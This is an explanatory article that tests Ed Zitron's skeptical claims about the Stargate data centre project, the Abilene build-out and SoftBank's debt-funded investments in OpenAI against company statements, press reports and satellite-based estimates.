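# Ed Zitron's skepticism of Stargate, SoftBank and OpenAI's infrastructure deals

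## Who is Ed Zitron, and what did OpenAI and its partners announce?

Ed Zitron is an English writer, podcaster and publicist who has become one of the best-known critics of the AI industry's finances. Since January 2025, much of his criticism has concerned OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the companies that have promised to fund, build or equip its data centres. The first big promise was Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI announced it with SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and within days Zitron doubted that the money was available. He has also doubted the agreements that followed with the cloud company Oracle and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

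### The newsletter, the podcast and the day job

Zitron began as a games journalist, moved into public relations and in 2013 founded a small agency, EZPR, which he still runs. He started his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, in 2020. It had 57,000 subscribers in early March 2025, according to his *Power Cut*, and later 105,000, according to the figure for advertisers in his *About Where's Your Ed At*. His podcast, Better Offline, had reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows by October 2025, according to a WIRED profile quoted in Roush's *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (2025). Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* describes Zitron as the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu has seen.

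Some of Zitron's writing is free. In July 2025 he charged $7 a month or $70 a year for an extra weekly edition, and some of his most detailed financial pieces, such as *How OpenAI Kills Oracle* from April 2026, are only for paying readers.

Zitron does publicity for AI companies while attacking the industry, as Craggs (2026) points out in *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, the print version of WIRED's profile. Longreads (2025) also notes that Zitron's agency, whose clients are mostly technology companies, has some in AI. Zitron therefore earns money both from AI firms and from readers who pay for the case against them. Neither interest determines whether the figures Zitron cites are correct. Most come from company accounts or from outlets such as The Information and the Wall Street Journal, where anyone can look them up, but some figures from late 2025 come from documents Zitron said he had seen.

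### A critique of the finances

In a November 2025 interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Zitron said his criticism began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman (Bateman and Zitron, 2025, *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*). The staff's devotion to Altman struck Zitron as cult-like. He looked for the revenue behind the excitement and found that the large technology companies would not publish it. Then in June 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year.

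Jon Bateman, the host, distinguished two kinds of critic. Some, like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argue that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) are a technical dead end. Others argue that the economics do not work, and Bateman counted Zitron among their leaders. In *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*, Goldman (2025) collected early objections from Marcus, who thought AI's potential was overstated, and from a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who worried about the concentration of power. Goldman assumed that the companies could afford the bet, given their trillion-dollar valuations. Zitron disputes that assumption because the two lead funders were a start-up with heavy losses and an investment group that would have to borrow.

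Bateman asked Zitron whether believing in a bubble requires thinking the technology is bad. Zitron said no, because the financial problem outweighs any hope for the technology. He also told Bateman that the models had stopped improving and that what users saw in 2025 was "pretty much what they're always gonna be like". Models have since improved a great deal. This affects the financial argument too, because any judgement that OpenAI cannot pay its bills depends partly on a guess about how much customers will pay for what the models can do.

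On the radio in January 2025, Zitron called Altman a liar, in On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* (2025). That accusation is his opinion of Altman, and the arithmetic does not depend on it.

### Why OpenAI needs other people's money

AI companies need computing power, or compute, to train and run their models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training creates or updates a model. Inference is running the model to respond to each request, so its cost grows with use. OpenAI has rented most of its compute. Until shortly before Stargate, it ran almost entirely on servers rented at a discount from Microsoft, its largest backer.

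According to Zitron's figures, broadcast on the radio program On the Media, OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Those figures imply spending of $8.7 billion, or $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, which is the ratio Zitron gave. OpenAI had to get the other $1.35 from investors or lenders.

By November 2025 Zitron had more detail. He told Bateman that OpenAI had spent $12.4 billion on inference from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2025, two or three times its revenue, before paying for training or staff. Zitron estimated the revenue himself. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so he divided those payments by 0.2. He called the result a minimum, and if it is, the ratio of inference spending to revenue is a maximum.

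The usual reply is that Amazon's cloud business and Uber also lost money for years. Zitron put Amazon's spending at about $68 billion in today's money over nine years and Uber's at about $33 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for the infrastructure behind OpenAI. For the last figure, he assumed that OpenAI accounts for perhaps 30% of Microsoft's capital spending, and he included servers that Microsoft owns and could rent to other customers. The figure gives a fair idea of scale but is a poor measure of OpenAI's own losses.

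Several financial terms come up again and again in the dispute:

- A gigawatt of capacity measures a data centre's size by electrical power. Some sources count the whole site and others only the computing equipment.
- Project financing is borrowing that one project's income repays, often kept off the balance sheet of the company that uses the project. Zitron's example to Bateman was a deal of about $30 billion for a Meta data centre, in which Meta guaranteed the debts in case it stopped leasing the site.
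- Remaining performance obligations are contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. In July 2026 Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Could Kill SoftBank and Oracle*, attributed more than $800 billion of such revenue, across several cloud companies, to OpenAI alone.
- Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. It can be perfectly legal, but such sales are weaker evidence of independent demand.
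- A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower means to replace with longer-term money.
- A margin loan is a loan secured on shares, where a fall in the share price can force the borrower to add collateral or repay.
- The loan-to-value ratio is debt divided by the value of the assets held, and SoftBank uses it as its borrowing limit. A company with debts of $20 billion and assets of $100 billion has a ratio of 20%. If the assets fall to $80 billion the ratio becomes 25%, without a dollar of new borrowing.

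### The announcement of 21 January 2025

Altman, SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son and Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison presented Stargate at the White House with President Trump, on Trump's first full day back in office. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint text that SoftBank also posted on its own site, described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI and would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". "Stargate" has since come to refer to data centres built for OpenAI more generally, as well as to the company.

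The initial equity was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund that invests in AI. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Microsoft, Nvidia and the SoftBank-owned chip designer Arm joined as technology partners, alongside Oracle and OpenAI. The companies said that building had already begun in Texas and that they were still finalising "definitive agreements".

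Trump told the audience that Stargate would invest "$500 billion, at least", while the companies wrote only that they intended to invest $500 billion. On the radio a week later, Zitron insisted that the figure was "up to" $500 billion. Those words do not appear in the companies' text, but he was right that it contained no firm commitment to the full amount. The first $100 billion reportedly included projects that were already under way, among them the Texas site at Abilene (S&P Global, 2025).

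The text did not include how much each partner would pay. The Information soon reported some figures, which Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025) repeated: SoftBank and OpenAI each planned to commit $19 billion and own 40% of the company, Oracle and MGX would contribute about $7 billion apiece, and the rest would come from limited partners (outside investors with no say in management) and debt. Other reports put SoftBank's and OpenAI's commitments at $18 billion each. Using the higher figures, the four funders' pledges come to $52 billion, about half of the "immediate" $100 billion and a tenth of the full $500 billion. Most of Stargate's money therefore depended on investors and lenders who had not yet agreed to provide it. This gap was no sign of deceit, since large building projects normally rely on debt for much of their cost.

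The next day, Elon Musk wrote on X that the main investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site. Musk was not a neutral source. He had co-founded OpenAI, was suing it, and owned a competitor, xAI, and he offered no evidence beyond "good authority". The Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank had roughly $30 billion in cash and Oracle $11 billion in cash and securities, figures that Fortune also carried. Each company could have covered its own reported pledge with little left over, but OpenAI could not have covered its pledge based on its 2024 results.

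### Zitron's first remarks

OpenAI's share of Stargate first caught Zitron's attention. *Deep Impact*, his long essay from late January 2025 about the Chinese company DeepSeek and its cheap new models, mentioned Stargate in a single sentence. It said OpenAI had pledged $19 billion, which it would "somehow" have to raise through more debt and equity, while probably raising another round just to stay in business. On 29 January he told On the Media that the pledge was about three times the most OpenAI had ever raised in one round, about $6 billion, and that the company was losing $5 billion a year. He concluded that it was "all a performance".

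In the essay, Zitron also made the more ambitious argument that nobody had a compelling case for spending hundreds of billions on data centres if DeepSeek could match OpenAI's models with fewer and weaker chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had answered this kind of argument by citing Jevons' paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource once it becomes cheaper. Zitron did not think it applied, because he believed cost had never been what kept people from using AI. Events went against him, and by November 2025 he was himself listing for Bateman the tens of billions that Google and Meta were borrowing as they built more data centres. This did not answer the narrower question of where OpenAI would find $19 billion, which Zitron kept returning to.

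### The Microsoft argument

A month later Zitron found what looked like evidence from inside the industry. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data centre leases totalling "a couple hundred" megawatts. It had also abandoned several negotiations over sites of more than 100 megawatts each, given up at least five parcels of land, and let letters of intent for more than a gigawatt expire. A letter of intent states that a company means to lease or buy, and may or may not be binding.

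Zitron thought the press had missed the last item. Microsoft had about 5 gigawatts of capacity in April 2024 and planned to add 2.5 more by mid-2025, so he estimated that it now had 6 or 7. One gigawatt is about 14% of the higher estimate. He compared that gigawatt with the whole data centre market of Tokyo or London, each about the same size. The comparison is loose because the city figures count only computing equipment, while Zitron's definition of capacity does not separate the equipment from the rest of the site.

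Zitron reasoned that because data centres take three to six years to build, a company that cancels them is making a judgement about demand years ahead. TD Cowen's analysts had linked Microsoft's pullback to OpenAI, and Microsoft had just loosened its exclusive arrangement with OpenAI, which let OpenAI turn to Oracle. Zitron concluded that Microsoft no longer wanted to expand on OpenAI's behalf and that it doubted the future of generative AI as a whole.

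The first conclusion has decent support. OpenAI had complained that Microsoft was too slow to provide servers, Microsoft had tired of OpenAI's constant requests for more, and OpenAI planned to get three quarters of its compute from Stargate by 2030. The second has much weaker support. The same analysts saw a "commensurate rise in demand from Oracle" connected with Stargate, which suggests the demand had moved from Microsoft to Oracle. Microsoft said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its construction but still planned to spend $80 billion in the year, and its finance chief had told investors in January that demand exceeded capacity.

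Zitron considered whether OpenAI was simply moving elsewhere, but asked why Microsoft would not then want the capacity for its own sales of OpenAI's models. He also conceded that the letters of intent, the basis of the 14%, were probably the weakest part of the argument. His later figures count against the second conclusion too, because they show that OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud was growing fast. Of the $12.4 billion he reported OpenAI had spent on inference, about $3.8 billion was spent in 2024 and $8.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

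The first conclusion was enough to give Zitron the shape of the case he has made ever since. If Microsoft would not build for OpenAI, OpenAI's growth depended on Stargate. Stargate depended on SoftBank, which was also about to lead OpenAI's next funding round, and SoftBank would have to borrow. Over the following year the commitments multiplied:

- March 2025: SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI.
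- July 2025: OpenAI and Oracle announced an expansion of their data centre partnership, and press reports in September valued their contract at $300 billion.
- September 2025: Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.
- October 2025: AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with chips for 6 gigawatts of capacity.
- February 2026: SoftBank agreed to invest a further $30 billion in OpenAI.

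Zitron doubts whether Stargate ever existed as the company its backers announced, whether SoftBank can pay what it has promised, and whether OpenAI and its suppliers can honour the compute agreements.

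## Did Stargate exist as announced, and is it being built?

Six months after the White House announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate had not completed a single data centre deal. *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off* (Brown and Jin, 2025) said that SoftBank and OpenAI had been at odds over crucial terms, including where to build. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, a trade press account of the same report, said the partners' near-term plan had shrunk to building one small data centre by the end of 2025.

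Within days, Zitron wrote in Where's Your Ed At that "Stargate does not exist as reported". He argued that the partners had never formed or funded the company they announced, that the site in Abilene, Texas, predated Stargate and had nothing to do with SoftBank, and that OpenAI and SoftBank had deliberately misled the public. He repeated these claims in *How OpenAI Kills Oracle* in April 2026 and added that construction was far behind schedule.

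### The company that the partners announced

Zitron's main evidence that the company did not exist came from Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, who said on a June 2025 earnings call that Stargate was not formed yet. In the same sentence, Asianet Newsable reported, she added that some of Oracle's business with OpenAI "is part of our future very much so". She was distinguishing that business from the joint company, which did not yet exist. On the previous quarter's call, Larry Ellison had told investors that Oracle had not signed a Stargate contract but that he expected a large one "fairly soon", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle yet to sign Stargate contract*.

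Zitron went further than Catz by turning her "not yet" into "never". Some press reports suggested that the company had been formed. Brown and Jin wrote of a "newly formed company", and Bloomberg had described a Stargate LLC with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as shareholders. Catz is a more reliable source because she ran one of the supposed shareholders and was speaking to its investors. In late April 2026, 15 months after the announcement, Zitron wrote that the partners had still not formed Stargate LLC.

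Meanwhile the companies had stopped describing Stargate as simply a new company. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center* (2025), a joint statement by the three in September 2025, called it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform". They now counted projects with CoreWeave, a cloud company that was not among the January partners. On this wider definition they had nearly 7 gigawatts planned and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. They also called the $500 billion a "commitment", whereas in January they had only said that they intended to invest it. In April 2026 Zitron defined Stargate similarly but less optimistically, as data centres that others were building for OpenAI in the hope of payment.

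Zitron's claim about money needs more qualification. He wrote that no funding had ever left anyone's bank account, but in the same piece he named two things SoftBank was paying for. One was a former car factory in Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank plans to make data centre parts with the manufacturer Foxconn. The other was a project SoftBank is building through its subsidiary SB Energy. But both are SoftBank's own investments, not the equity that the four funders had reportedly pledged to a joint company. In the agreements that followed, OpenAI also bypassed any such company and signed directly with Oracle and later with SB Energy.

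### Who started Abilene and who paid for it

The Abilene project is certainly older than Stargate. Land clearing began on 31 May 2024, nearly eight months before the announcement, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres using satellite images and public records. Five months before the announcement, the developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas plant there and received it in six days, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Zitron found reports that Microsoft had earmarked the site for OpenAI by July 2024. He wrote that Elon Musk's xAI had been first in line, but that Musk withdrew because he thought Oracle was moving too slowly.

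A Crusoe spokesperson told Zitron that the money for construction came from a joint venture between Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, and that SoftBank "is not and has not been involved". Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. The Journal's sources also said that OpenAI was using the Stargate name for Abilene and for a second Texas site, in Denton, even though SoftBank was not involved in either.

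Zitron also wrote in July 2025 that SoftBank did not appear to be involved in any data centre OpenAI used. Two months later the partners announced five more sites. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* explained that OpenAI and Oracle were funding three of them. The other two, in Milam County, Texas, and at Lordstown, were SoftBank's. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* lists SoftBank as the owner of the chips at Milam, but the site had no computing power online in July 2026. SoftBank was therefore building for OpenAI by then, though OpenAI could not yet use the site.

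### Whether the partners meant to mislead

Zitron's charge of deliberate deception starts with the wording of the January 2025 announcement. The companies gave SoftBank "financial responsibility" for Stargate and then wrote that the buildout was already under way, "starting in Texas". Most readers would have concluded that SoftBank was paying for the Texas site, in Abilene, and Zitron counted at least 15 news stories that attributed the site to Stargate. At the announcement, Ellison said ten buildings were under construction, with ten more to follow, when Crusoe was building eight. In September 2025, SoftBank joined a statement calling Abilene "our flagship site".

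The partners gave a false impression and repeated it. Zitron infers from the gap between their words and later events that they did so on purpose. The same facts fit a less sinister explanation, that they announced a plan before they had agreed on it and then fell out over the details. They had written in January that they were still finalising agreements. They would also be unlikely to argue over where to build if they had never meant to build anything, and Catz would hardly have told investors that the company did not exist if Oracle was trying to hide this. They could have exaggerated for publicity in either case. In April 2026 Zitron himself wrote that the companies had conspired to mislead the public "in my opinion".

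### Abilene's timetable

The plan at Abilene is for eight buildings, each with about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 400,000 in all. Sources give the campus's size as either 1.2 gigawatts, which covers the whole site, or a little over 800 megawatts, which covers only the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that each building needs about 103 megawatts for its computing equipment and about 147 megawatts once cooling and everything else is included, so eight buildings need about 824 megawatts for equipment and roughly 1.2 gigawatts in total.

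Lancium, which owns the land, said in a May 2025 presentation that all 1.2 gigawatts would be online by the end of that year. The target for the last six buildings later became mid-2026, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe began raising the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were live, the fastest construction Cleanview had measured. Epoch AI thinks only one was fully running by then, and the other not until December. The Information reported that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time that winter.

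OpenAI had also planned to extend the campus to 2.1 gigawatts, but in March 2026 it gave up the extension and Microsoft took it. Zitron put Microsoft's lease at 700 megawatts. Epoch AI's April survey of the sites, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), gives 900 megawatts, possibly because it includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had decided to put the capacity elsewhere, while Zitron cited a Journal report that lenders were reluctant to finance more compute for Oracle. Either way, Stargate lost nearly half of the enlarged campus. Microsoft's interest in the extension is hard to reconcile with Zitron's argument a year earlier that Microsoft doubted the future of generative AI.

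The dispute over the schedule intensified in April 2026. Epoch AI estimated on 17 April that four buildings were running. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational and that delivery of all eight buildings "remains on schedule". Because 200 megawatts is enough for only two buildings, Epoch AI cut its estimate to two the same day. It also moved its expected date for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Zitron also counted two buildings running. His sources said that workers had finished constructing the third but had installed hardly any equipment in it, and that the campus could not be complete before April 2027.

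Zitron was right about the number of buildings and that the project was late. According to building permits, Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but Cleanview reported that they were still offline in June. Oracle also missed the mid-2026 target for the whole campus.

Deliveries then sped up. On 10 September Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's co-chief executive, told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, to the customer. Four of them came less than five months after the first two, because the builders had been working on several at once.

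Epoch AI's current estimate, updated on 1 November 2026, is higher still, at 824 megawatts of computing equipment in operation at Abilene, which means all eight buildings are running. It projects no further growth there. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans visible in satellite images, uses them to estimate how much computing equipment a site can support, and checks the result against permits and company statements. It expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Abilene is better documented than most sites, and Epoch AI had six separate figures for the power each building needs, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts including overheads.

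The date for the last two buildings is the weak point, since nobody has observed them in operation. They had roofs in the latest satellite image, from late July, and Oracle gave no date for them in September. Epoch AI estimated that building 8 would be ready by early November because in March it looked roughly as building 3 had the previous September, about seven months before building 3 started operating. But elsewhere in the same entry, Epoch AI also lists building 3 as starting in late May, after eight months, which would put building 8 in late November. If Cleanview is right that building 3 was still offline in June, the same reasoning would put building 8 in December or later.

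The last firm count is therefore six buildings. Zitron's forecast for Abilene looks too pessimistic, because only two buildings were left and Magouyrk's statement came seven months before April 2027, but it could still prove correct.

### The other sites

In April 2026 Zitron described the rest of Stargate as "patches of land with a few steel beams, if that". Epoch AI's survey that month broadly supports him. It covered six sites besides Abilene, and none had any capacity in operation. The power figures here are for whole sites:

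| Site | Planned power | Chip owner | State in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Oracle | First of ten buildings partly roofed |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Oracle | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Oracle | Foundations |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Oracle | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SoftBank | First building framed, with roofing |
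| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank | Some land cleared |

Zitron and Epoch AI drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Zitron reasoned that Abilene had taken two years to produce two buildings, so the other sites could not be ready before the start of 2029. Epoch AI projected that the other sites would be complete in the last quarter of 2028, only months before Zitron's earliest date, except for Lordstown, for which it gave no date. It concluded that the $500 billion project was now "more than pure ambition", because construction had started early enough to finish by 2029.

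Work has continued since. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reports that the contractor Walbridge broke ground on the $16 billion Michigan site in June. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that construction in Shackelford County was well under way by October, and that in November Texas approved a gas plant of almost 2.6 gigawatts to power the campus. The developer's earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs.

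The Doña Ana site in New Mexico, also known as Project Jupiter, is in more trouble. It is to run on gas-powered fuel cells, but in March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied them. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that the gas problem could delay the campus by one or two years, according to ServerNews' Russian-language article *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026).

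In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explained that Oracle was keeping the lease but wanted to be able to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 date. Oracle said the project "remains on our planned schedule", and Blue Owl, whose subsidiary is building the campus, said the notice did not change the financial commitments. The notice may have been a precaution, but Oracle evidently thought a delay likely enough to prepare for one.

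Satellite images are little help here because they don't show gas contracts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* reports structural work in June and projects completion at the end of 2028. Epoch AI added a year to the date in a stormwater permit, which leaves some margin, but the result is not an estimate of when the gas will arrive.

### The lease from SB Energy

These sites are being built whether or not a company called Stargate owns them, so it would be wrong to read Zitron's "does not exist" as meaning that nothing is being built. SoftBank had no part in Abilene, but its role in the building grew much larger in August 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on its largest planned campus, in Pike County, Ohio, which SoftBank's SB Energy will build, own and operate. The lease covers about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the whole complex is to have about 10 gigawatts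 of power, roughly as much as the seven Stargate sites together.

The lease commits OpenAI to less than its size suggests, because OpenAI will start paying for capacity only as SB Energy completes it, and the development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and the rest by 2032. Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of certain losses on the first 4.25 gigawatts if OpenAI fails to pay, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. SB Energy can therefore borrow against Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's.

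Very little of the campus exists. Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026, but in mid-November SB Energy was only beginning to grade a limited area, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). The company expected to start building the 800-megawatt phase before the end of the year. It had also cut the area in its permit application from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500, partly to avoid a cultural site, and the change had delayed a federal permit. SB Energy told Forster that it still planned 10 gigawatts and that the application did not cover every part of the project.

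The power supply is no further along. The 800 megawatts can run largely on existing lines, but the rest needs new power plants and about 50 miles of new transmission line, which the state had not yet approved in August. The developers plan up to 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation and hope to start on the first 2 gigawatts in early 2027.

On 18 November the county's commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet with SB Energy. They were seeing the full text for the first time, according to *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026), which drew on a recording of the meeting. The county's lawyer said at the meeting that there would be no money until the two sides signed a definitive agreement, which would not happen that day.

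## Can SoftBank afford to fund OpenAI?

SoftBank's Ohio campus is still mostly a plan, but SoftBank has been buying OpenAI shares since September 2024 and had paid $64.6 billion for them by October 2026. Zitron doubted in 2025 that it could afford them. SoftBank Group is mainly a holding company, and the businesses it has stakes in, above all Arm and OpenAI, bring in far less cash from their operations than it has promised to spend. It has to sell shares or borrow to pay for anything large, so the dispute is about how much it can sell and borrow.

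### The sum of April 2025

In April 2025, just after SoftBank agreed to lead OpenAI's funding round, Zitron added up its promises in Where's Your Ed At:

- $30 billion for OpenAI shares, or $40 billion if no other investors joined in
- $3 billion for OpenAI's software
- $19 billion for Stargate

In all, that came to $52 billion or $62 billion, and SoftBank had to pay at least $20 billion by the end of the year. SoftBank had promised to borrow no more than 25% of the value of its holdings. Zitron put the holdings at $229 billion, which gave a limit of just over $57 billion. On these figures, SoftBank could barely borrow enough for the lower total and not enough for the higher one. Zitron expected SoftBank to sell assets, and he thought it "near-impossible" for the company to keep giving OpenAI the $40 billion a year he believed OpenAI needed.

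The $57 billion is only a rough guide. SoftBank calculates its loan-to-value ratio using net debt (debt minus cash), according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), so its existing debts used up part of the $57 billion and left it less room to borrow than Zitron's sum implied. But shares that SoftBank buys with borrowed money count as holdings, so each purchase raises the limit. Without any existing debt, SoftBank could have borrowed about $76 billion to buy OpenAI shares, because that is a quarter of the $305 billion it would then have held. SoftBank also allows a ratio of up to 35% in an emergency.

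Zitron also left rising share prices out of his calculation, and he mentioned asset sales without giving a figure for them. If the holdings gain $40 billion, the limit rises by $10 billion. Selling $10 billion of shares for cash cuts net debt by $10 billion but lowers the limit by only $2.5 billion, which frees $7.5 billion for new borrowing.

Some of SoftBank's commitments also did not come due. The $19 billion was for a company that the partners had not formed. The $3 billion was an annual figure, and Zitron could find no proof that SoftBank had begun to pay it. The joint venture set up to sell OpenAI's products to Japanese businesses started only in November 2025, according to SoftBank Corp. (2025), the group's telecoms arm, and its main product was not due until 2026. The main test of whether SoftBank could afford to fund OpenAI was therefore the shares.

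Zitron also cited a warning from the credit rating agency S&P that SoftBank's financial condition would probably deteriorate and that a downgrade was possible. But another agency, Moody's, raised SoftBank's rating from Ba3 to Ba2 in September 2025, according to SoftBank Group. Ba2 is still a junk rating, or below investment grade.

### The July 2025 prediction

By July 2025 SoftBank had paid $7.5 billion. In Where's Your Ed At, Zitron predicted that SoftBank might be unable or unwilling to go beyond the current funding round, and might not be able to afford any further investment in OpenAI. He also doubted the current round, because he saw no sign that SoftBank was preparing to send the $20 billion or more due by December. He thought the relationship was "an elaborate ruse" that made SoftBank look innovative and made OpenAI appear to have a rich long-term backer.

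OpenAI also faced a legal obstacle, because it had to convert from a non-profit into a for-profit company by the end of 2025. If it missed that deadline, Zitron wrote, the $30 billion that investors still owed would shrink to $10 billion. In April he had called a successful conversion the best case.

In October 2025, OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). It then owned about 11% of OpenAI. Two months later, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in three payments. Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's November results, confirms that SoftBank made all three on schedule.

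| Date | Paid to OpenAI | Source of the money, as SoftBank described it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | Bank loans |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5 billion | Partly the sale of Nvidia shares |
| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | Bridge loan |
| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | Bridge loan |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | Bonds issued in September |

These payments total $60 billion. Separate purchases since September 2024 account for the other $4.6 billion. SoftBank now owns about 13% of OpenAI.

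Zitron's prediction was wrong. SoftBank finished the first round on time and then invested as much again. But he was right to expect that it would have to sell assets. SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia in October 2025 for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

SoftBank's borrowing limit was also a constraint. The ratio was 20.6% at the end of December 2025, and the holdings minus net debt were worth about ¥31 trillion, according to AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*. Those figures imply holdings of about ¥39 trillion and net debt of about ¥8 trillion. If SoftBank had then borrowed the whole $30 billion and nothing else had changed, the ratio would have risen to about 29%, above the normal limit but below the emergency one.

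Instead, the holdings rose in value. Gains on OpenAI helped SoftBank to a net profit of $11.6 billion in January to March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026). Arm's share price also rose. Huxiu's *孙正义又去借钱了，百亿美元继续押注OpenAI* (2026), a critical article on a Chinese business site, points out that SoftBank's net debt grew from ¥8.2 trillion to ¥10.8 trillion while its ratio fell, and attributes the fall to Arm's shares alone. SoftBank stayed within its limit because its assets gained value, which Zitron's calculation had left out. The ratio will rise again if their prices fall.

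### The argument of July 2026

SoftBank borrowed first and looked for longer-term money afterwards. On 27 March 2026 it arranged a bridge loan of up to $40 billion from JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks. The loan was unsecured and due on 25 March 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank drew $10 billion from the loan on the day of each of its next two OpenAI investment payments, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and a matching notice for the second tranche.

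By July 2026 Zitron could no longer argue that SoftBank would fail to pay. In *The Hater's Guide To SoftBank*, he argued instead that it was paying with debt it could support only if OpenAI went public. He put the parent company's debt alone at about $76 billion. SoftBank had already sold its Alibaba and Nvidia shares, and 85% of its Arm shares and 70% of its shares in SoftBank Corp. were tied up in loans. Zitron also wrote that it had sold all its T-Mobile shares, but a passage he quotes from The Economist lists T-Mobile among its remaining holdings. That left OpenAI as the main asset that could still bring in large sums.

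OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so SoftBank cannot quickly sell $100 billion of them, and neither could a lender that seized them. Once a company is listed, its shares have a daily price and a ready market, so banks will lend against them. Zitron expected SoftBank to seek a margin loan as soon as OpenAI listed, and he thought SoftBank's future depended on OpenAI listing and keeping a high share price. He still considered bankruptcy unlikely because SoftBank matters so much to Japan's economy.

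Zitron had good evidence that banks disliked OpenAI shares as collateral. SoftBank tried in the spring to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake. According to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026), it cut the target to as little as $6 billion in May because several lenders were unwilling to price a loan against an unlisted company, and then the smaller loan stalled too. Zitron calculated that $6 billion was only 6% of what the stake was supposedly worth.

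SoftBank reopened the talks at the start of July and offered to guarantee the loan, so that the banks could claim the money from SoftBank itself if the shares did not cover it. This time it got the $10 billion. Zitron's earlier joke that a borrower offers such a guarantee when the shares are worth nothing goes too far, since other investors were paying cash for OpenAI shares at the time. But the guarantee supports his narrower point that the shares were poor collateral by themselves. The banks were relying on SoftBank's credit, which Huxiu attributes mainly to SoftBank's stake of about 90% in Arm.

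### Is the debt ratio a fair measure?

Zitron also quoted The Economist, which in May 2026 called SoftBank's loan-to-value figure "something of a fantasy" because it left out $28 billion borrowed against shares in Arm and the Japanese telecoms business.

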